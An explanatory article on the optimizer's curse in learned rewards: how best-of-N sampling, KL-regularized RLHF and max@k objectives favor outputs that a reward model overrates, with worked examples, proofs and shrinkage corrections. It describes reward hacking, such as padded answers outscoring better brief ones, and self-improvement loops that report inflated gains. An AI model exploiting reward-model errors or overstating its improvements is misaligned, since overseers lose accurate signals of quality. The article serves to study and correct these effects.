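# The optimizer's curse in learned rewards: how favoring the best-scored outputs selects reward-model error

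## Reward models and the ways their scores are optimized

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an output, usually text from a language model, and returns a single score estimating how good the output is. Developers use reward models where no program can check quality directly, such as for the helpfulness of an answer or the tone of a letter. In mathematics and coding, they can often use an automatic checker instead. To get higher-scoring outputs, developers either generate several and keep the one with the highest score, or train the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Such training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward model is built from people's judgments.

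Because a reward model's score is an estimate, searching for high scores finds overrated outputs as well as good ones. How much does selecting on these scores improve true quality, and when does more selection make the outputs worse? Do objectives that give the most weight to the best-scored outputs aggravate the problem, and do caps and other transforms of the reward reduce it?

### Fitting scores to human comparisons

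The raw material is a set of choices. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every output y has a score r(y), and that the chance of a judge picking y₁ over y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

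P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen output scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, and training adjusts the scores more strongly in the second case. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing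 and the zero point is arbitrary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the zero point by shifting each reward model's scores so that the language model's outputs average 0 before optimization.

Reward-model scores are estimates, partly because the training data are limited. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold, this sampling error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. But the assumptions include a single scale of quality shared by all annotators, who in fact differ in expertise, attention and values. Collecting more of the same judgments also does not remove a bias they share.

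Preference labels also don't record why an annotator chose one answer over another. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to 21 language models. The question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises the reader to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is more accurate, more cautious and many times longer. If the language model's representation of the text stays fixed, fitting the reward model reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Any feature that tends to accompany preferred answers can then gain weight, whether or not it was the reason for the preference.

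### Score, true reward and error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the relation between the estimate and its object as

U = V + X.

Here V is the true reward, which is how good an output is by the standard the designers care about. U is the proxy reward, the score that the reward model assigns to the output. The difference, X = U − V, is the reward-model error, which is positive when the score is too high. The sum U = V + X is meaningful only if U and V share a scale and a zero point.

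Suppose a user asks how long to soft-boil an egg. A brief answer gives the time and one tip about cold water. A padded answer gives the same time in its fourth paragraph, after general background. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the brief answer has a true reward of 1.0 and a score of 0.9, while the padded one has a true reward of 0.6 and a score of 1.5. The errors in the scores are then −0.1 and +0.9. The true rewards imply that a judge would pick the padded answer 40% of the time, but the scores imply 65%.

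Rewarding length is a well-documented error in reward models. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), scores have tracked length independently of content since RLHF was first used on language models, and longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously take length as a sign of quality. But some of the credit for length is deserved, because people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and some explicitly ask for them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes this point about its own attempt to remove the effect of length.

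Reward models do not all err in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). An older model chose the correct answer over the wrong one no more often than chance when the correct answer was concise, but at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. An answer that these newer models overrate might well be a short one.

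### Selecting by score and training on it

A policy is anything that assigns probabilities to outputs, and the base policy is the language model before optimization. Suppose the base policy gives only three answers to the egg question: the brief one 45% of the time, the padded one 5% of the time, and a vague one ("until it is done") 50% of the time. The vague answer's true reward and score are both 0. The average error over these outputs is 0.45 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0 = 0, so anyone who checked the reward model on ordinary samples would find it right on average.

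Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. It leaves the language model unchanged but uses more computation per query. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. In the example, best-of-N returns the padded answer whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N. That is 5% for one draw, 19% for four, 56% for sixteen and 96% for sixty-four. With sixty-four draws, users almost always see the padded answer, even though it was too rare to matter in the average error.

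Reinforcement learning changes the language model's own probabilities. Left to maximize the score alone, it can drift far from the text on which the reward model was trained, so developers usually subtract a penalty for the distance traveled. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the base policy π₀:

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over all outputs y.

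The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Putting probability on outputs that the base policy rarely gave increases it sharply. A policy that always gave the brief answer, which has probability 0.45 under the base policy, would have a divergence of log(1/0.45), or 0.8 nats. One that always gave the padded answer, which has probability 0.05, would have a divergence of log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. Best-of-N also diverges from the base policy, although it involves no training. If outputs practically never tie in score, its divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 nats for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand.

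The training objective is then to maximize the average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the policy on the right-hand side π\*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Put this in place of U in the objective, and the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving β log Z − β D(π‖π\*). The first part does not depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, that is, when π equals π\*. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows where the objective points.

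At β = 0.5, the three egg answers have weights 0.45 × e^1.8 = 2.72, 0.05 × e^3 = 1.00 and 0.50 × e^0 = 0.50. Dividing each weight by their sum, 4.23, gives the middle column below. The last column repeats the calculation at β = 0.1.

| | Base policy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer (V = 1.0, U = 0.9) | 45% | 64% | 2% |
| Padded answer (V = 0.6, U = 1.5) | 5% | 24% | 98% |
| Vague answer (V = 0, U = 0) | 50% | 12% | under 0.001% |
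| Average score | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1.49 |
| Average true reward | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.43 | 2.84 |

Under the base policy, the brief answer is nine times as likely as the padded one. The padded answer scores 0.6 higher, which multiplies its odds relative to the brief answer by exp(0.6/β). At β = 0.5 that factor is 3.3, so the brief answer remains more likely and gains most of the probability that the vague answer loses. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 400, so the padded answer becomes more likely than the brief one.

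### Overstatement, slower gain and decline

People often run together three different things that can happen to true reward while the score climbs.

The score may overstate true reward. In the table, it does so under both optimized policies, by 0.15 at β = 0.5 and by 0.88 at β = 0.1, although the error averaged zero before optimization. Selection alone can produce such a gap, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Overstatement misleads anyone who uses the score to predict true reward, but it doesn't necessarily make the outputs worse. A reward model that rated every output exactly half a point too high would still rank them correctly.

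True reward may also rise more slowly than the score. Between the base policy and β = 0.5, the average score rises by 0.46 and the average true reward by 0.31. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the error X is pure noise, independent of the true reward V, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, true reward rises half as much as the score on average. The fraction is never negative, so in this model more optimization always helps, but by less than the increase in score.

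True reward may instead fall. When β drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the average score rises by another 0.55 while the average true reward falls by 0.18. True reward peaks at about 0.81, near β = 0.37. Only this fall in true reward is overoptimization as Gao and colleagues use the word, which means optimizing a learned proxy so far that the true objective suffers. An overoptimized policy can still be better than the base policy. At β = 0.1 the average true reward is 0.61, compared with 0.48 for the base policy, but stopping earlier would have given a higher one.

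The term "overoptimization" is used more loosely than it is defined. Gao and colleagues themselves also use the gap between score and true reward to measure it. They could compute that gap because their experiments used a large "gold" reward model, in place of human judgment, to supply the true reward. In their noise-only model, however, the gap keeps widening while true reward keeps rising. A widening gap is therefore evidence of overstatement, and to establish overoptimization an experimenter has to observe a fall in V or a stand-in for it.

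## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

In the egg example, the reward model overrated the padded answer every time. The optimizer's curse arises even when the errors follow no pattern, because picking the highest score favors outputs whose errors happen to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several options, such as investments, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They proved that clients who follow such advice will be disappointed on average, even if the analysts have no bias toward optimism.

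### Definition and proof

Let the options have true values V₁, …, Vₙ and estimates U₁, …, Uₙ. Smith and Winkler assume that the estimates are conditionally unbiased:

E[Uᵢ | V₁, …, Vₙ] = Vᵢ for every option i.

Whatever the true values are, each option's estimate would average out to its true value if the analyst repeated the work many times with fresh errors. If w is the option with the highest estimate, U_w is that estimate, and V_w is the option's true value, then the expected disappointment is E[U_w − V_w]. The optimizer's curse is the theorem that this quantity is never negative. It is positive whenever the errors sometimes lead the analyst to choose an inferior option.

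The proof takes two lines. Let t be the truly best option. Then

U_w − V_w ≥ U_t − V_w ≥ U_t − V_t, and E[U_t − V_t] = 0.

The winner w has the highest estimate, so U_w is at least U_t. Option t has the highest true value, so V_w is at most V_t. The winner's error, U_w − V_w, is therefore at least U_t − V_t. If each estimate is unbiased, U_t − V_t averages zero, because the true values alone determine which option is t. The winner's estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value.

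The argument works without normal distributions, independent errors or equally accurate estimates, but the errors must average zero at each level of true value. An average of zero over all options is not enough. Suppose that half of a language model's outputs are good, with a true reward of 10 and a score of 9, and half are poor, with a true reward of 0 and a score of 1. The errors average zero overall, but best-of-N nearly always returns a good output, whose score is too low. A reward model that scores everything too close to the middle can therefore underestimate the outputs that best-of-N selects.

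### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates of their values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Since the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is also 0.85. If the standard deviation were $10 million, the expected disappointment would be $8.5 million.

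The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. If a single estimate falls below v with probability F(v), the highest of n independent estimates falls below v with probability F(v)ⁿ. A standard normal estimate is below 1 about 84% of the time, but the highest of three is below 1 about 60% of the time and the highest of ten about 18%. The expected disappointment is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

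Options of equal value are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. When the true values differ, the best option wins more often, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler spaced three options evenly, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, and calculated the disappointment for a range of spacings. Their published figures were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to the simulation and replaced the numbers:

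| Spacing Δ, in standard deviations of the estimates | Disappointment printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old figures match the average gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, but the winning estimate should be compared with the true value of the option chosen. At a spacing of 1.0, the winning estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's value of 1. But the decision-maker picks a worse option 27% of the time, so her choice is worth only about 0.68 on average. This further gap of 0.32 brings the average disappointment to 0.54. Ben-Haim's notes still contain the old figures, and anyone who relies on them will think the curse fades much faster than it does.

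The highest estimate is less inflated when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the chosen option's estimate is correct on average.

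### The Gaussian case

In best-of-N the options are random draws from the base policy, so true reward varies along with the error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviations σV and σX. The score U = V + X is then also normal, with standard deviation s, where s² = σV² + σX². Let m_N be the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws, so that m₃ is the 0.85 of the example above. The highest of N scores averages

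E[winner's score] = m_N s.

To find the winner's true reward, split V into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, V = bU + R, with b = σV²/s². The covariance of V and U is σV², because X is independent of V, and the variance of U is s². This choice of b therefore leaves R uncorrelated with U, and since all the quantities are jointly normal, R is independent of U. The choice of winner depends only on the scores, so R averages zero for the winner as for any other draw. It follows that

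E[winner's true reward] = b m_N s = m_N σV²/s,

and the rest of the winning score, m_N σX²/s on average, is error. The ratio b is the fraction that Gao and colleagues derived for the gain in true reward per point of score.

With σV = σX = 1, s is 1.41 and b is 0.5. For N = 100, m_N is 2.51, so the winner's score averages 3.55 and its true reward averages 1.77.

| Outputs drawn (N) | m_N | Winner's average score | Winner's average true reward |
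|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

True reward rises in every row, but slowly, because m_N grows only about as fast as the square root of log N. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws adds just 0.52 points. Noise also reduces the gain, since choosing by true reward would give 2.51 from the same hundred outputs. True reward still rises with N when the reward model is much noisier. With σX = 3, errors make up 90% of the variance in scores, and at N = 100 the winner scores 7.93 but has a true reward of 0.79. The score greatly overstates the true reward, but the output is still better than an average one, and a larger N would improve it further.

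The optimizer's curse alone is therefore not overoptimization. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, likewise criticizes the forecast rather than the decision. True reward can fall as N grows only if the errors depart from this model, for instance by depending on quality or having heavier tails.

### Auctions, regression to the mean and overfitting

The phrase "winner's curse" comes from auctions, and the classic case is oil companies bidding for drilling rights. An oil field is worth roughly the same to every bidder, but each company has to estimate how much oil the field holds. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and it overpays unless it bids well below that estimate. The optimizer's curse instead affects a single party that estimates the value of several options. That party has no rivals, and it may be right to take the option with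 the highest estimate.

The mathematics is similar, and many authors now use the auction term, "winner's curse", for both. For example, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to randomized tests of product changes at Meta. When the company uses the same test to pick a change and to measure its effect, the measured effect is too high on average.

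Regression to the mean requires no choice between options. In the Gaussian example with equal variances, a single output with a score of 3 has an average true reward of 1.5, and one with a score of −3 has an average true reward of −1.5. In best-of-N, this effect explains why the winner's true reward is lower than its score on average. But the optimizer's curse also holds for a fixed list of options, such as Smith and Winkler's three, which need not come from a population with a mean to regress to.

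Overfitting means fitting a model or a decision so closely to one sample of data that it performs worse on new data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) describes the optimizer's curse as closely related, since a decision chosen to look best on a sample will look better there than it is. A reward model that has overfitted its training comparisons will have larger errors. The curse appears when someone then selects outputs by score, whether the errors come from overfitting, too little data or careless annotators.

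Suppose each option has two unbiased estimates with independent errors. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that if one chooses an option by the first estimates and uses its second estimate to forecast its value, the forecast equals the true value on average. However, the choice then uses only half the evidence.

The post also describes how reinforcement learning uses this idea. The Q-learning algorithm estimates the value of an action partly from the highest estimated value among the actions that could follow it, so the curse affects every update. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the following action and the other to estimate its value. The equivalent for a language model is to have separate judges rate the outputs that the reward model selected. Their ratings correct the forecast only to the extent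 that the judges don't share the reward model's errors.

### Keeping only apparent improvements

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, an open-weight Qwen model reads its current instruction and four cases it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a small set of test items and adopts the highest-scoring version if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting customers' banking queries and solving grade-school math problems.

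The pre-registered part of the work had eight runs in each of four combinations of model and task. Loops that used 16 test items finished with scores 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy, while with 256 items the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing on more items shrinks these errors because they come from the small number of items. A reward model's error on a given output can't be reduced by scoring that output again, because the score will be the same.

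The Gaussian formulas describe the best-scoring candidate whether or not the loop adopts it. A loop that adopts only apparent improvements adds a further bias, which Hu and Tang illustrate with a single rewrite of an instruction. Suppose the measurement noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation e, and the rewrite lowers true performance by exactly e. The measured effect is unbiased, but the loop adopts the rewrite only if the noise exceeds +e. This happens 16% of the time, and when it does, the noise averages 1.53e. An adopted rewrite therefore shows an average gain of 0.53e, although it lowers true performance by e. This is an instance of the optimizer's curse in which the other option, keeping the current instruction, has a gain of exactly zero and no measurement error.

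This filter matters because most rewrites were harmful. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of later versions improved on the one they would replace. When a newer Qwen model started from a competent instruction and used 16 items, the average reported gains were 12.5 points on question types and 14.1 on banking queries, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points, respectively.

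In theory, such a loop can lower true performance at every step while the measured scores suggest improvement. This would happen if all rewrites were equally harmful and each round used fresh test items. The experiments show little sign of such a steady decline. The exploratory runs showed an apparent loss on banking queries, but it shrank to 0.6 points in the pre-registered runs, with a standard error of 0.7.

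### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before anyone sees the estimates. They call the result "disciplined skepticism". In the Gaussian case with prior mean μ, the corrected estimate is

V̂ = μ + b(U − μ), where b = σV² / (σV² + σX²).

This adjustment is called shrinkage. The factor b lies between 0 and 1, and the formula pulls noisier estimates further toward the prior mean. In the example with equal variances and a mean of zero, b is one half, so the winning score of 3.55 shrinks to 1.77, which is the winner's average true reward. When the prior mean is uncertain, Smith and Winkler suggest shrinking toward a weighted average of a general prior mean and the mean of the estimates.

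The correction removes the curse because each option's V̂ is its average true value given the scores. The scores determine the winner, so the winner's average true value given those scores is its V̂. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that picking the highest V̂ is also the best use of the scores, because any other rule would sometimes pick an option with a lower average true value.

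Shrinking the scores doesn't change their order when they share a prior and have equal normal noise, because every score shrinks toward the same mean by the same factor. With a mean of 0 and a factor of 1/2, for example, scores of 3 and 2 become 1.5 and 1. Best-of-N therefore returns the same output, with a less biased estimate of its quality. In training with a KL penalty, however, multiplying all scores by b has the same effect as dividing β by b, which strengthens the penalty.

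Estimating an option's value more accurately and choosing a better option are separate goals. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, distinguishes the bias in the winner's estimate from regret, the loss from not having picked the best option. It finds that the right correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker wants to reduce.

Equal noise preserves the ranking if the noise is normal, but may not otherwise. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which true values are either −1 or +1 and errors are either −10 or +10. A score of 9 can arise only from a true value of −1, and a score of −9 only from a true value of +1, so the option with the lower score is better.

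### Options with unequal noise

Suppose that true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a reward model scores two outputs. The first resembles the model's training data, and its score of 2 has an error with standard deviation 0.5. The second is unusual, and its score of 3 has an error with standard deviation 2. The shrinkage factors are 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 1.6 for the first output and only 0.6 for the second, even though the second scored higher.

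A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others each hold 45 coins but have very noisy labels, the highest of which is 60. Picking the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50, and adding more noisy boxes makes this mistake more likely.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that picking the highest estimate can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible rule when hidden rewards come from an unknown distribution and the estimates have normal errors of known but differing sizes. In their construction, a few estimates have enormous errors and the rest have none. One of the noisy estimates is almost always the highest, but the reward behind it is only average. A rule that ignored the noisy estimates would pick the best of the remaining rewards.

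Subtracting a penalty proportional to the size of the error, as some methods for reward models do with an estimate of uncertainty, can provably fail just as badly as picking the highest estimate. Options with very noisy estimates still win if the penalty is small, and a large penalty rules out many options with modest errors that were worth considering. Shrinkage instead takes more off a high estimate than off a middling one with the same noise, but it requires knowing how true rewards vary.

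Their own rule requires only a ranking of the boxes from least to most noisy. It draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that share of the boxes, starting with the least noisy, and picks the one with the highest estimate. If half of the boxes have small enough errors, the rule gets on average at least one eightieth of what someone who could see inside every box would get. This guarantee is weak in practice, but neither of the two simpler rules guarantees any fixed share of the best possible result.

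The self-improvement loops fit the same pattern because they choose between a rewrite with a noisy measured gain and no change, which has a gain of exactly zero. Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points in their true effects and 8 points in the independent measurement errors. The corrected gain is then positive only if the measured gain exceeds 2 × 8²/4² = 8 points. A loop that adopts every rewrite with a measured gain above zero will accept many that it should reject.

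### Where the prior comes from

All of these corrections depend on the prior, and Ben-Haim questions in his notes where it would come from. Disappointment is guaranteed to average zero only when the true values follow the assumed distribution. In the earlier case of N = 100 with both standard deviations equal to 1, the winner scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77. A developer who believes that true rewards have a standard deviation of 2 will multiply the score by 0.8 and forecast 2.84, which is still 1.06 too high. One who believes that the standard deviation is 0.5 will multiply by 0.2 and forecast 0.71, which is 1.06 too low. If the prior is wide enough to express near-total ignorance, this factor approaches 1 and the correction barely changes the score.

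One solution, called empirical Bayes, is to estimate the prior from the data. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for optimizing prompts, applies this to the measured gain of each new version it promotes. It shrinks each gain toward the mean, only slightly if the measurement is precise but almost all the way if it is noisy. In the deployment data, the noise was larger than the variation in true effects, so the correction was substantial.

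Mudd and colleagues warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. They add a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to limit the damage from a poor prior. In a later version under the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the method reduces bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions are substantially wrong. Their evidence comes from simulations and Meta's own experiments.

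In a product test, the number of users gives a standard error for each measured effect, so analysts can estimate the variance of the true effects by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured effects. A reward model returns a score without a standard error. The variance of its scores gives σV² + σX², but a developer cannot separate the two terms without another source of information about quality, such as careful human ratings of a sample of outputs.

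Hu and Tang used separate pilot runs to build a prior from the average effect of a rewrite and the spread of effects. Their loops then adopted a rewrite only if its estimated gain was still positive after being shrunk toward that average. Calibrated thresholds like this helped on isolated decisions with fresh test items. Over whole runs with 16 reused items, however, the loops ended 2.1 points below those that kept any apparent improvement, with a standard error of 1.1. The loss was largest on the math problems, where the prior came from a single pilot run. Measuring again worked better than correcting the old measurement. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 items not used in the selection removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain.

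## Objectives that count the best outputs most

Best-of-N selects among a language model's outputs without changing the model. Developers can also train a model for best-of-N by maximizing the expected highest score among several outputs instead of the average score. Such an objective is risk-seeking, meaning it gives high-scoring outputs more weight than an average does. If the scores come from a learned reward model, the extra weight goes to the outputs whose scores are most likely to be too high.

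### How the objectives weight scores

The best-known risk-seeking objective is max@k, the expected highest score among k outputs drawn from the policy:

max@k = E[max(U(y₁), …, U(y_k))].

An output's quantile u is the share of the policy's outputs that score lower. The highest-scoring of k draws lies below quantile u with probability u^k, so its density at u is k u^(k−1). Max@k is therefore an average of all the policy's scores, weighted by k u^(k−1). At k = 1 every output has the same weight, and the objective is the mean. At k = 8 the top tenth of outputs gets 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of the weight. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the same expression to describe the outputs that best-of-N returns.

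With pass-or-fail scores, max@k becomes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k outputs passes. If a single output passes with probability w, pass@k is 1 − (1 − w)^k.

Another option is to average only the scores above some quantile, such as the top tenth, and ignore the rest. A smoother one is exponential utility, which Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use for training:

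(1/η) log E[e^(ηU)], with η > 0.

When η is close to zero, the objective is close to the mean score, and as η grows, it approaches the highest score the policy can produce. Slightly raising an output's score U raises the objective in proportion to e^(ηU), so e^(ηU) is the output's weight.

| Objective | Weight on bottom half | Weight on top tenth | Weight on top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | 10% | 1% |
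| max@8 | 0.4% | 57% | 8% |
| max@64 | practically 0% | 99.9% | 47% |
| Average of the top tenth | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Exponential utility (η = 1, normal scores with standard deviation 1) | 16% | 39% | 9% |

### Why developers want them

Many systems make several attempts and keep one. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares a policy that always scores 6 with one that averages 5 but whose best of two outputs averages 7.5, as would happen if each output were equally likely to score 0 or 10. Training on the mean score favors the first policy, but someone who can try twice and keep the better output should choose the second, provided the scores are right.

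Ordinary training can even lower a model's chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt. The reward was the fraction of tests that a program passed. On programming-contest problems, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The trained model was more confident and gave less varied answers.

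The other motive is exploration. Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with a hundred options. The best has a reward of 1.0, and the policy starts out concentrated on the second-best, which has a reward of 0.6. In a standard policy-gradient update, an option's log-weight changes by its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. If the policy almost never tries the best option, that option's log-weight barely changes while the log-weight of a common, decent option increases, so the best option can become less likely. Training on mean reward stayed at 0.6, while training on exponential utility with η of 4 or more reached 1.0. They also prove that a large enough η always makes the best option more likely, though beyond some point a larger η slows learning.

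On math benchmarks, their method raised pass@32 by about 4 points on average compared with GRPO, and single-attempt accuracy was about the same or better. But for two of the models, it did not beat the untrained model at very large numbers of attempts.

Other methods give up some single-attempt accuracy. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained a Gemma model on math problems. Training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised the share of problems it solved at least once in sixteen attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%, but lowered the share it solved in a single attempt from 22.2% to 20.7%. Their toy example shows why this trade can make sense. The policy aims at a target number but can't hit it exactly, and the reward rises as the result approaches 1 and drops to zero above 1. A larger k moves the best target closer to 1, because more attempts can overshoot as long as one lands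 just below it.

### Estimating the gradient of max@k

Policy-gradient training samples outputs and changes each one's probability in proportion to the credit it receives. Max@k depends on k outputs jointly, so it isn't obvious how much credit each should get. The simplest approach gives all k outputs the highest score in the group. This is correct on average, but within a single group the worst output receives as much credit as the best, a problem Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking".

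A better approach subtracts the highest score among the other k − 1 outputs from each output's credit. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, since the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the output. The top output's credit is then its lead over the second-highest score, and every other output's credit is zero. Averaged over many groups, an output's credit is its expected improvement over the best of k − 1 others.

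Walder and Karkhanis make fuller use of the samples by drawing n outputs, with n larger than k, and averaging over every subset of size k. With n = 8 and k = 4, there are 70 subsets. The top-scored output ranks first in 35 of them, the second-best in 20, the third in 10, the fourth in 4 and the fifth in 1. The three lowest never rank first. Bagirov and colleagues derive the same gradient differently and extend it to outputs sampled from a slightly older version of the policy, which are common in practice.

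Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out that an expected improvement is never negative, so this credit never directly discourages a sampled output. They instead credit each output with the average highest score of the subsets that contain it, minus the average for the subsets that don't. These credits sum to zero in every batch. In their experiments with a Llama model, an approximate measure of gradient variance was 77% lower by the end of training than with the uncentered credit. They also show that several of the 2025 estimators equal theirs apart from scaling.

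All of these methods estimate the gradient of the highest score. If an output scores highest because the reward model overrates it, the methods still credit it for its lead. A lower-variance estimator follows the score more closely, including the score's errors.

### The argument that training favors overrated outputs

The argument against using these risk-seeking objectives with a learned reward is that they favor overrated outputs more than training on the mean does. They give extra weight to high scores, which contain more positive error than average.

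Scores contain no error if the check is exact, such as when a sound proof checker verifies a proof of a correctly stated theorem. An error that is the same for every output also does no harm.

By definition, the objective gives high scores extra weight whenever k is above 1. This has little effect if the policy's outputs all score nearly the same, because the weighted and unweighted averages are then nearly equal.

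Whether high scores contain more positive error depends on the reward model. The linear trend of error X against score slopes upward when Var(X) + Cov(V, X) is positive, as it always is when the errors are unrelated to quality V. The trend slopes downward if the reward model underrates good outputs and overrates poor ones enough to make this sum negative, as when outputs worth 10 and 0 score 9 and 1. Experience with best-of-N suggests that this is not the usual case. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance rises and then falls as N grows, and the fall would not occur if higher scores always meant better outputs.

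Training on the mean also favors overrated outputs, because a one-point overestimate raises an output's credit as much as a one-point gain in true reward. Favoring overrated outputs does not necessarily make the results worse, since in the Gaussian case true reward still rises with the score.

Training on the mean score and training on max@2 differ when scoring errors cancel out. Suppose that every output of Zhang and colleagues' second policy is really worth 5, so that its scores of 0 and 10 are off by −5 and +5. The best of two outputs still scores 7.5 on average, but the user receives an output worth 5. The policy that always scores 6, if those scores are right, is better for one attempt and for two. The mean would have identified it as better because the second policy's errors average zero. They don't cancel under max@2, which mostly excludes the underrated outputs.

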